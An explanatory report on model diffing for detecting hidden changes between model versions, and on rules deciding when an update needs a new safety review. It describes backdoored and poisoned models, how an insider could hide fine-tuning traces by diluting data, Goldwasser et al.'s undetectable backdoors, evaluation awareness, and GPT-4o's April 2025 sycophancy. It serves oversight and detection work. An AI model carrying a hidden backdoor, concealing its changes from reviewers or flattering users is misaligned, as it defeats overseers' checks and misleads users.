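A hash or recomputed answers can show an investigator that the served model isn't the approved one, but not what the new weights do. Reviewers have the same problem after an authorised update. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical Heron 2 releases Heron 2.1 and declares one change, extra training to refuse cyberattack requests. The weight files have new hashes, and the reviewers have to find out whether the training changed anything else.

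Someone who has both sets of weights can subtract one from the other, compare the two models' activations on the same text, or compare their answers. Researchers call this model diffing.

### Subtracting the weights

For each table of weights $W$ in Heron 2 and the matching table $W'$ in Heron 2.1, the reviewer computes

$$D = W' - W, \qquad r = \frac{\|D\|}{\|W\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the developer says that it trained only certain layers, $r$ should be zero everywhere else.

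To compare two versions, a reviewer can subtract their weights and divide the size of the difference by the size of the original weights. This ratio, $r$, is usually small after fine-tuning. Two separately trained models have unrelated weights, so $r$ would be about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.4, in most weight matrices. That would expose the swap Banerjee and Aarne describe, in which an adversary trains a compromised model separately. But a value of 1.4 doesn't prove an attack, because engineers can reorder a model's internal units without changing its answers, and this also makes entries in the same position unrelated. The reviewer should therefore line up the units before subtracting.

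Developers often fine-tune a model with a low-rank adapter and then merge the adapter into the weights. The reviewer can recognise this by writing $D$ as a sum of simple tables, each made from one column $u_i$ and one row $v_i^{\mathsf T}$ of length one:

$$D = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}$$

The strengths $s_i$ are called singular values. A table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has 8,192 of them. A rank-16 adapter consists of two thin tables that share an inner dimension of 16. It may change every entry, but at most 16 singular values of $D$ will be nonzero. If the reviewer finds 20 nonzero singular values, someone may have merged a second adapter of rank 4.

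Rounding partly obscures the adapter's changes. Suppose a typical weight is 0.02 and the adapter typically changes it by 0.0001. In the 16-bit format bf16, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding moves each merged weight by up to 0.00006. These errors spread over all the singular values and produce none larger than about 0.006. The adapter's 16 singular values would be about 0.2 each if they were equal, so they still stand out.

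Rounding to 4 bits with a step of 0.007 would produce singular values of up to about 0.37, which would hide those of the adapter. The reviewer should therefore subtract one version's 16-bit weights from the other's, using the files from before quantisation. An adapter ten times weaker would mostly disappear even at 16 bits, because most weights would round back to their old values, and so it would mostly be missing from the served model too.

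Subtracting the weights shows where they changed and by how much, but not what the change does. An insider could train a hidden behaviour into the declared adapter, and $D$ would still have 16 large singular values. If the developer trains all the weights, almost every entry changes and $D$ has no such structure, so the reviewer has little to check except the size of $r$.

### Traces of fine-tuning on ordinary text

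Fine-tuning on one narrow subject can leave a trace in a model's activations even when the model reads text about something else. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tuned models beside their originals on 10,000 samples of general text. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer:

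$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(h'_j(x_n) - h_j(x_n)\big)$$

Differences that depend on the particular text largely average out, which leaves any constant shift. To interpret this shift, the researchers inserted it into a prompt and recorded which words the model predicted. They also added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model wrote. One test model favoured cats after training only on lists of numbers. When the researchers added the shift and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply began with "a cozy cat coffee".

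The study covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Training had implanted false facts in 20 of them, for example about baking cakes. Others had been trained to give dangerous advice or to conceal a word in a guessing game. An AI agent that saw readings of the models' internal representations and could send five prompts to both versions identified the broad subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent without the readings managed 39 per cent, although it could send 50 prompts.

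These traces are so clear partly because researchers train their test models on narrow data. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can reduce its errors by favouring cakes in every context. Adding one ordinary document for every ten narrow ones weakened the trace considerably, and when there were as many ordinary documents as narrow ones, the agents usually failed. Broad chat training left little or no trace. An insider could therefore hide the trace by mixing in ordinary text, although this also noticeably weakened the implanted facts in one of the three base models tested.

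Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, get better results on such diluted training by comparing the raw scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. For token $v$ after text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell'_v(x) - \ell_v(x)$$

With the recommended settings, the reviewer takes 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary texts, lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and finds which tokens appear most often in these lists. This method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every level of dilution, up to two ordinary documents for each narrow one.

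Kocher and colleagues also examined a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Other researchers had implanted 52 false claims in it about what automated graders prefer, then trained it to conceal them. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the claims. "Chocolate", for example, matched a claim that graders prefer recipes containing it. A claim about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text. They could match tokens to claims because they had the list of claims. A reviewer without the list could see "chocolate" and know to ask the model about it, but would not know what was wrong with the model.

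Score differences can also make a rare behaviour frequent enough to notice. The reviewer generates answers from the amplified scores

$$\ell'_v + \alpha\,(\ell'_v - \ell_v)$$

Suppose an update raised the probability of the first token of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in 10,000. With $\alpha = 1$, amplification raises it roughly another 100-fold, to about 1 per cent. If the reply depends on a trigger, this works only on prompts where the update raised the probability even without the trigger. Kocher and colleagues warn that strong amplification makes the text incoherent. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a related method that starts from vague openings. It recovered implanted names and figures word for word, again from narrowly fine-tuned models.

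### Crosscoders

A single activation value is hard to interpret because it usually contributes to many concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe each set of activations as a sum of a few items from a long list of directions, called features. A crosscoder learns one such list for two models. It gives each feature one strength $f_j(x)$ for text $x$, but a separate direction in each model. Leaving out constant terms,

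$$h(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j, \qquad h'(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d'_j$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the activations of the old and new models. If only the new model uses a feature, $d_j$ should be close to zero. The reviewer can rank the features by

$$R_j = \frac{\|d'_j\|}{\|d_j\| + \|d'_j\|}$$

A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means that only the new model does. The reviewer then reads the texts that activate a highly ranked feature most strongly. Steering, which adds the feature's direction to the model's activations, shows whether the feature affects the answers.

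Early crosscoders marked many features as new that the old model already had. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces this error to a training penalty that limited the number of active features but grew with the length of each feature's direction in both models. If the old model used a feature weakly, the crosscoder could reduce the penalty by setting the feature's direction for that model to zero. It could also represent a shared concept with one feature for the new model and a combination of other features for the old.

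To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measure how well a supposedly new feature explains the old model's activations. They find the multiple $\beta$ of the feature that best fits each model, and take the ratio $\beta_{\text{old}}/\beta_{\text{new}}$. A ratio near zero means the feature is new, and a ratio near one means both models have it. They compared the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The original kind of crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, but most failed such tests.

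The correction, called BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. Most of the features it marked as exclusive passed, including ones for refusals and for false statements by users. But over full answers, the activations that the corrected crosscoder did not describe accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as those it did.

Narrow fine-tuning is harder for a crosscoder to find, because the few features involved contribute little to ordinary text. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026, *Delta-Crosscoder*) reserve 80 per cent of the crosscoder's features for those that may differ between the two models, and train these to predict how the models' activations differ. They also have each model answer 100,000 prompts and run all the answers through both models, so that the training text contains more of what fine-tuning changed.

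Kassem and colleagues tested their method on ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion weights, examining the three highest-ranked features in each. In all ten, they found at least one feature connected with the planted behaviour, although steering had only a weak effect in the model that favoured cats. An earlier design succeeded on six models, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. When they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, every score lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference.

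The ten successes may overstate how well the method would catch a secret change. By default, Kassem and colleagues trained the crosscoder partly on the test model's own fine-tuning data, which someone investigating a swap wouldn't have. They report that leaving that data out did not qualitatively change the results. Two identical copies are also an easy control. A harder one would be two versions without a secret change whose weights still differ throughout, as those of Heron 2 and Heron 2.1 might.

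A reviewer can't subtract the weights of two models with different architectures, and a new generation often has a new architecture. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare such models by giving each its own set of features that the other cannot use, alongside a shared set. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B. They also found an unexpected feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model cite copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

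Most of the features that seemed exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depended on the random seed used to train the crosscoder. The Party feature appeared in all three runs comparing Llama with Qwen, but the American feature and the narrower Chinese ones appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening and testing whatever it finds separately.

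### Comparing answers with a language model

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that needs only the two models' answers. A language model reads both versions' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users and lists the differences in each pair. Software groups similar differences, and a language model turns each group into a claim, for example that one version uses more tables. A language model then checks the claims against answers to 500 other prompts.

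Kempf and colleagues compared this simpler method with one that passes the answers through a third model and looks for features that are active more often for one version. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the simpler one gave more useful descriptions. For example, it showed that a version organised information in tables, while the feature-based method showed that the version used more vertical bars and hyphens.

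Both methods found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A manual check confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent, and the share containing formatted equations from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent.

Researchers had trained a Gemma model to assume that the user was female, but neither method found this hidden assumption because the model never stated it in its answers to these prompts. Both methods in the study read only answers, so their similar scores don't show that crosscoders or activation differences are unnecessary. The scores do suggest that a reviewer should start by comparing answers, which is simple and requires no access to the weights.

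### Use in system cards

Anthropic has used model diffing on at least one released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, the model's system card describes using it to track how evaluation awareness, the tendency to recognise when it is being tested, emerged during training. Kocher and colleagues cite a section of the same card on amplifying score differences. Comparing checkpoints this way can show a developer which stage of training introduced a behaviour, and so which stage to change. Neither paper mentions Anthropic changing the model as a result.

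Jiralerspong and Bricken also suggest that model diffing might have exposed the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release, but they didn't test this. Anthropic describes using features and other interpretability methods to investigate Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour. Those methods can help explain one model, but they don't by themselves show what changed since the previous one.

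### Why a comparison can miss a planted behaviour

The best results come from models in which researchers planted one narrow behaviour. A real update may combine training on new conversations, code, refusals and tool use, each of which changes some features for legitimate reasons. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists attributing a feature to fine-tuning as an open problem, and warns that extracted features may not faithfully reflect what the model represents. The largest model in the experiments above has 70 billion weights, and the crosscoder experiments used models with at most 20 billion.

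Descriptions of features can also mislead. Jiralerspong and Bricken's software labelled one feature of GPT-OSS-20B as a general "OpenAI" feature, but strengthening it made the model claim to be ChatGPT. Kempf and colleagues' feature-based method described a model that gave dangerous financial advice as using more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encouraged harm. A reviewer who skimmed the start of that description might have dismissed it as a matter of style.

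Cryptography sets a further limit on what any such method can guarantee. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that under certain assumptions the person who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Let $M$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde M$ a backdoored one. For every test $A$ that runs in a feasible time,

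$$\big|\Pr[A(M) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde M) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. In other words, the test raises an alarm about equally often for both.

The theorem's assumptions depend on what the tester can see. If the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, the theorem applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), and the only assumption is that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoor activates when the input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key, and nobody without the key can construct such an input.

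If the tester can also read the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple models, in which training adjusts an output layer on top of randomly generated features. It also holds only if a particular mathematical problem, related to those behind some modern encryption, is hard to solve. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers and then trains the model normally, so a lineage record that listed the data, code and settings but not the random numbers would look correct.

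The stronger proof doesn't cover large language models, and the theorem doesn't imply that every backdoor is well hidden. The theorem also applies to a tester who has no clean copy of the model for comparison. If someone replaced Heron 2 with a backdoored version, checking the hash would still reveal the replacement. The theorem matters more for Heron 2.1, because its weights are supposed to differ from Heron 2's and no clean copy of it exists.

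### Checking a difference against the declared changes

The developer should list its changes before the reviewers begin comparing the versions, because it can explain almost any finding afterwards. For Heron 2.1, the developer might declare that it merged a rank-16 adapter into the attention layers (which combine information from different parts of the text), trained the adapter on a dataset with a given hash, and expects the model to refuse more cyberattack requests. Once the developer has signed this list, the reviewers can work through five steps.

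1. **Subtract the weights.** They note any table that changed without being on the list, any change of higher rank than declared, and any change of unusual size.
2. **Repeat the declared training.** A separate team starts from Heron 2 and uses the declared data and settings with new random seeds. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from the beginning, so the team can make two or three of these control versions.
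3. **Compare behaviour and activations.** The reviewers apply the same methods to Heron 2.1 and to the controls, and train each crosscoder with several seeds. A difference that also appears in the controls probably comes from the declared training.
4. **Match the findings to the list.** Someone who did not write the declaration does the matching, and marks a finding as unexplained if the connection needs a long argument.
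5. **Test what is left.** The reviewers write prompts about each unexplained finding, send them to both versions, and steer the relevant features to see whether they affect the answers.

If the declared dataset is poisoned, training on it may give the controls the same hidden behaviour as Heron 2.1, and comparing the models could then miss it. The reviewers therefore have to examine the dataset as well.

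The results for Heron 2.1 might look like this:

| Finding | On the list? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 16 large singular values in each attention table | Yes | Accept |
| More refusals of cyberattack requests | Yes | Measure the increase, and check for refusals of harmless requests |
| More tables in answers, also in the controls | No | Add to the list as a side effect |
| 40 rows changed in the table that represents words | No | Find out which words, and ask who changed them |
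| "Ballot" and "turnout" score higher on unrelated text, but not in the controls | No | Test both versions on questions about elections |

A declared change that reviewers can't find also needs explaining. If Heron 2.1 was meant to refuse more cyberattack requests than Heron 2 but reviewers find no increase, the training may have failed, the reviewers may have the wrong files, or their methods may be too weak to detect the change.

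The reviewers can measure how often their comparison misses hidden behaviours by asking a colleague to plant known behaviours in copies of Heron 2 and counting how many they find. Suppose they find a third, about the share of implanted claims that Kocher and colleagues matched to tokens. If they had put the chance of a hidden behaviour in Heron 2.1 at 2 per cent, finding nothing would lower it only to about 1.3 per cent. The reviewers send this detection rate and any unexplained findings that survive the tests to whoever decides whether the update needs a new safety review.

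## Deciding when a change needs a new safety review

After reviewers compare the hypothetical Heron 2 with Heron 2.1, someone has to decide whether the differences call for a new safety review. The developer should set the rule for deciding this before it builds the update, because staff facing a launch date have a reason to call any change small.

Suppose the developer makes 200 changes a year to the model and its serving stack, and five of them raise the risk enough to matter. A full review takes two weeks, so one team can do about 25 a year, and would need eight years to review every change. If the team reviews only the changes flagged by a quick test, and the test flags four of the five risky changes and a tenth of the harmless ones, the team has about 24 reviews to do and misses one risky change. Raising the test's threshold might cut this to six reviews, but the team could then miss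 three of the risky changes.

Delaying a repair can also be dangerous. If users get past Heron 2's cyber filter 50 times a day, they will get past it 700 more times during a two-week review of the repair.

### Six possible triggers

| Trigger | Harmless changes it flags | Risks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of hash | A new file format, a corrected spelling in a prompt | Anything the manifest omits |
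| Added training compute | Long training on harmless material | Cheap fine-tuning, new prompts, weaker filters |
| Elapsed time | A model that nobody has altered | A harmful change made the day after a review |
| Measured capability gain | Better scores on harmless tasks | Greater willingness to cause harm |
| Behavioural difference | New wording or formatting | Behaviour the tests don't measure |
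| Removal of a safeguard | Replacement of a filter with a better one | Changes to the weights |

A model's hash changes too often for every change to trigger a full safety review, but each new hash is a good reason to classify the change behind it. The developer can apply its other review rules only to changes it knows about.

The compute used to change a model is easy to measure but only loosely related to how dangerous the change is. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes $6 \times 10^{18}$, a millionth as many. That could be enough to weaken the model's refusals, but it would fall below any practical compute threshold.

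A time limit is the only one of the six that covers a model nobody has changed. Such a model can still become more dangerous, because users find better prompts and connect it to new tools.

Triggering a new review when measured capability rises tracks the actual risk more closely, but the developer has to run part of the review to measure the gain. Behavioural tests can reveal that a model has become more willing to help with an attack, which a capability score may not show. A rule that requires a new review when a safeguard is removed should also cover changes to settings, because raising a filter's blocking threshold weakens the filter and is harder to recognise than deleting it.

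### How Anthropic's trigger has changed

Anthropic formerly used compute and time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo such an assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model's performance on automated tests in risky subjects had improved as much as if engineers had trained the earlier model with four times the compute. Anthropic called this a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which counts better training methods as well as more computing.
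- Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used the calendar because it had no good way to measure their effect.

A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the executive in charge of the policy could order an assessment anyway.

The time limit was originally three months. In 2024 Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days late, then extended the limit to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that the extra days had produced better evaluations and that a longer interval would avoid rushed testing. The argument is reasonable, but the episode also shows that a company can loosen a voluntary rule soon after breaking it.

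Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of using a fixed compute trigger. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model within 30 days if it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The same requirement applies if it finds that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those already analysed.

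These triggers can respond to dangers that a compute count would miss, but an outsider can't easily check whether Anthropic has applied them correctly. The policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number.

Even a threshold with a number can be hard to apply. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. It revised the definition in April and July 2026, and acknowledged in July that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

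Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing, which bases this finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic says it doesn't think this model meets the threshold, but is uncertain. Both statements can be true because a company can meet the threshold without any particular model meeting it, which limits the threshold's use in deciding whether to review a single release.

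The policy also lets Anthropic pause when no trigger requires it to. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the High level before deploying it, and a model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy it. OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's advice.

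OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, along with smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply. A model can therefore need a new assessment even if its weights, and so its hash, have not changed. To catch unexpectedly large gains, OpenAI has to test even the updates that staff expect to be minor.

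Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, first used numerical thresholds and later moved to judgement. In May 2024 it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its September 2025 framework instead calls for a further risk assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

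### Rules in law

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter gives the EU's AI Office a report justifying why each model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. More training, new tools or a serious incident could do this. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model on the EU market. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

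Under a separate European Commission guideline, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's legal duties for the modification if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model trained with $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, the limit would be $2 \times 10^{24}$, or more than 3 trillion tokens of further training. A company could remove the model's refusals with far less compute. The guideline makes more sense as a way to spare small companies a large developer's paperwork than as a test of whether a modification is dangerous.

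California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, but the law sets no numerical test. New York's RAISE Act also uses the phrase "substantially modified". Leaving the definition to developers lets them adapt it as the technology changes, but if two companies make the same change, only one of them might publish a report.

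### Internal use, prompts and filters

| Rule | Internal use | Changes to prompts and filters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version 3.4 | Covers models whose risks significantly exceed those already analysed | Anthropic tries not to raise the risk, and generally reports noteworthy changes later |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Covers significant agents that greatly advance the frontier | Covered if the existing reports no longer apply |
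| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Covers large-scale internal deployment for some capabilities | Covered only through their effect on capability |
| EU Code of Practice | Mainly concerns models on the EU market | Covered if they materially undermine the case for safety |
| SB 53 | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from it | Depends on each developer's criteria |

Anthropic always includes internal models it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers its review process before internal deployment. OpenAI has a second document for complying with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* extends that document's processes to internal deployments in some cases, for risks from models that get around human oversight.

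The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. His objection does not cover the Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires reports on some internal models.

None of these rules automatically requires a new safety review after an ordinary edit to a system prompt, although the Grok incident showed how much one edit can change a model's answers. Under Anthropic's policy, the public might not learn of a loosened filter until the next Risk Report, up to six months later. Developers therefore need their own rules for reviewing changes to prompts and filters.

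### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

A new review also has to test for the problem the change introduced. In April 2025 OpenAI evaluated an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and released it even though it made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

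The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

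Before the release, OpenAI's tests gave mixed results:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style.
- No deployment test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users.

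OpenAI's leaders released the update, giving the favourable figures more weight than the testers' impressions. The figures were weaker evidence than they looked, because users in the trial expressed much the same preference that had helped cause the problem.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

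Within days of the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try updates early, and announce even subtle changes. It had not proactively announced this update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. These early promises don't show how well the new process has worked.

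A hash check would have passed throughout, since OpenAI was serving the model it had approved. A compute or capability threshold would probably have missed the problem too. A behavioural comparison could have caught it, but only if it tested for sycophancy or used open-ended methods to find what had changed.

The combined update needed testing because OpenAI builds its models by combining separate changes. Ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, counting the option of making none. A developer can't test every combination, but it can fully test the one it plans to release.

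OpenAI could undo most of the effect within days, but withdrawing a model that has helped someone design a weapon would not remove that person's knowledge. The developer should therefore set a lower threshold for a new safety review when a change's possible harm is irreversible.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get changes to a medical device approved in advance. Congress authorised these *predetermined change control plans* in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for software that uses AI two years later. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another application. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could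 significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

For example, a company might sell software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner, as long as the software still finds at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of scans. The company and the FDA agree on the pass mark before anyone knows the result, so the company can't lower it afterwards so that a weak update passes.

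Heron 2's developer could treat its weekly filter updates this way. The safety reviewers would approve a plan requiring each new filter to block at least 98 per cent of 2,000 known attacks and no more than 0.5 per cent of harmless requests. With 2,000 attacks, the measured blocking rate has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. The developer would put a filter into service the same day it passes, and send any that fails to the reviewers. The team should replace some of the attacks regularly, or engineers may train the filter to recognise the ones in the test.

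The approach works better for a filter than for a general model's weights. Stroke software has one stated purpose, and doctors can establish whether a patient had a stroke. Heron 2 has no comparable limit on its uses, so nobody can list in advance everything that further training might change. A plan based on the tests OpenAI had in April 2025 might have automatically allowed the GPT-4o update.

### How small changes add up

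Suppose the developer reviews any update that changes Heron 2's risk score by more than a threshold $T$. It releases four updates, each of which raises the score by 30 per cent of $T$. If the developer compares each update with the previous release, none of them triggers a review. Compared with Heron 2, the last version to have a full review, the fourth has changed by

$$4 \times 0.3T = 1.2T$$

and is 20 per cent over the threshold. An employee could also exploit the weaker rule deliberately by splitting a large change into small ones.

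Compute thresholds have the same problem, except that the increases multiply. Three releases that each multiply effective compute by 1.6 raise it about 4.1 times in total, enough to pass a fourfold limit. Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided the problem by measuring from the last comprehensively assessed model. FDA guidance similarly tells manufacturers to compare a changed device with the version the agency last cleared, and to consider all changes since then together.

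Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is less clear. Under it, Anthropic compares a new public model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. If Anthropic publishes a brief analysis with each release, the baseline can move forward each time without a full Risk Report. The regular reports limit how long this can continue.

The developer should measure the total change instead of adding up the scores for each update. A sum would trigger unnecessary reviews when updates cancel out, and it could understate the change when they reinforce each other, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o. The baseline should be the exact version that evaluators tested, which may be an earlier checkpoint than the one released. A quick test of a later version should not make that version the new baseline.

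Separate thresholds can also miss a combined risk. If an update makes harmful answers 30 per cent more damaging and a weaker filter lets through 30 per cent more of them, the expected harm rises by 69 per cent ($1.3 \times 1.3 = 1.69$), even though each change alone might fall below its threshold. Someone should therefore test the current model with its current filters, prompt and tools before each release.

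### A sample set of change classes

The table illustrates how Heron 2's developer might apply these ideas, and is not any company's actual policy. If a change fits more than one class, the developer uses the strictest. Any change moves to the "major change" class if the deployed system as a whole has passed a threshold since the last full review, or if that review is more than six months old.

| Class | Examples | Required tests | Approvers |
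|---|---|---|---|
| Same computation | New file format, weights split across more machines | Repeat the conversion and compare hashes | Two engineers |
| Planned change | Weekly filter update within an approved plan | The plan's tests and pass marks | Safeguards team, under the reviewers' earlier approval |
| Prompt or settings | New system prompt, routing rule or filter threshold | Refusals, sycophancy and a trial with a small group | Product manager and safety reviewer |
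| Converted weights | Quantisation, merged adapter | Refusals and dangerous capabilities, compared with the approved checkpoint | Safety reviewer and a second signer |
| Further training | New conversations or code, changed reward signals | All the tests above, expert testing and a comparison with the last fully reviewed version | Safety reviewer and a second signer, either of whom can require a full review |
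| Major change | New base model, powerful new tools, removal of a safeguard, autonomous internal research | Full safety review | Head of safety and outside evaluator |
| Emergency repair | Return to an approved release, stricter filter | Hash check and a short safety test | Engineer and safety reviewer on call; normal review within three days |
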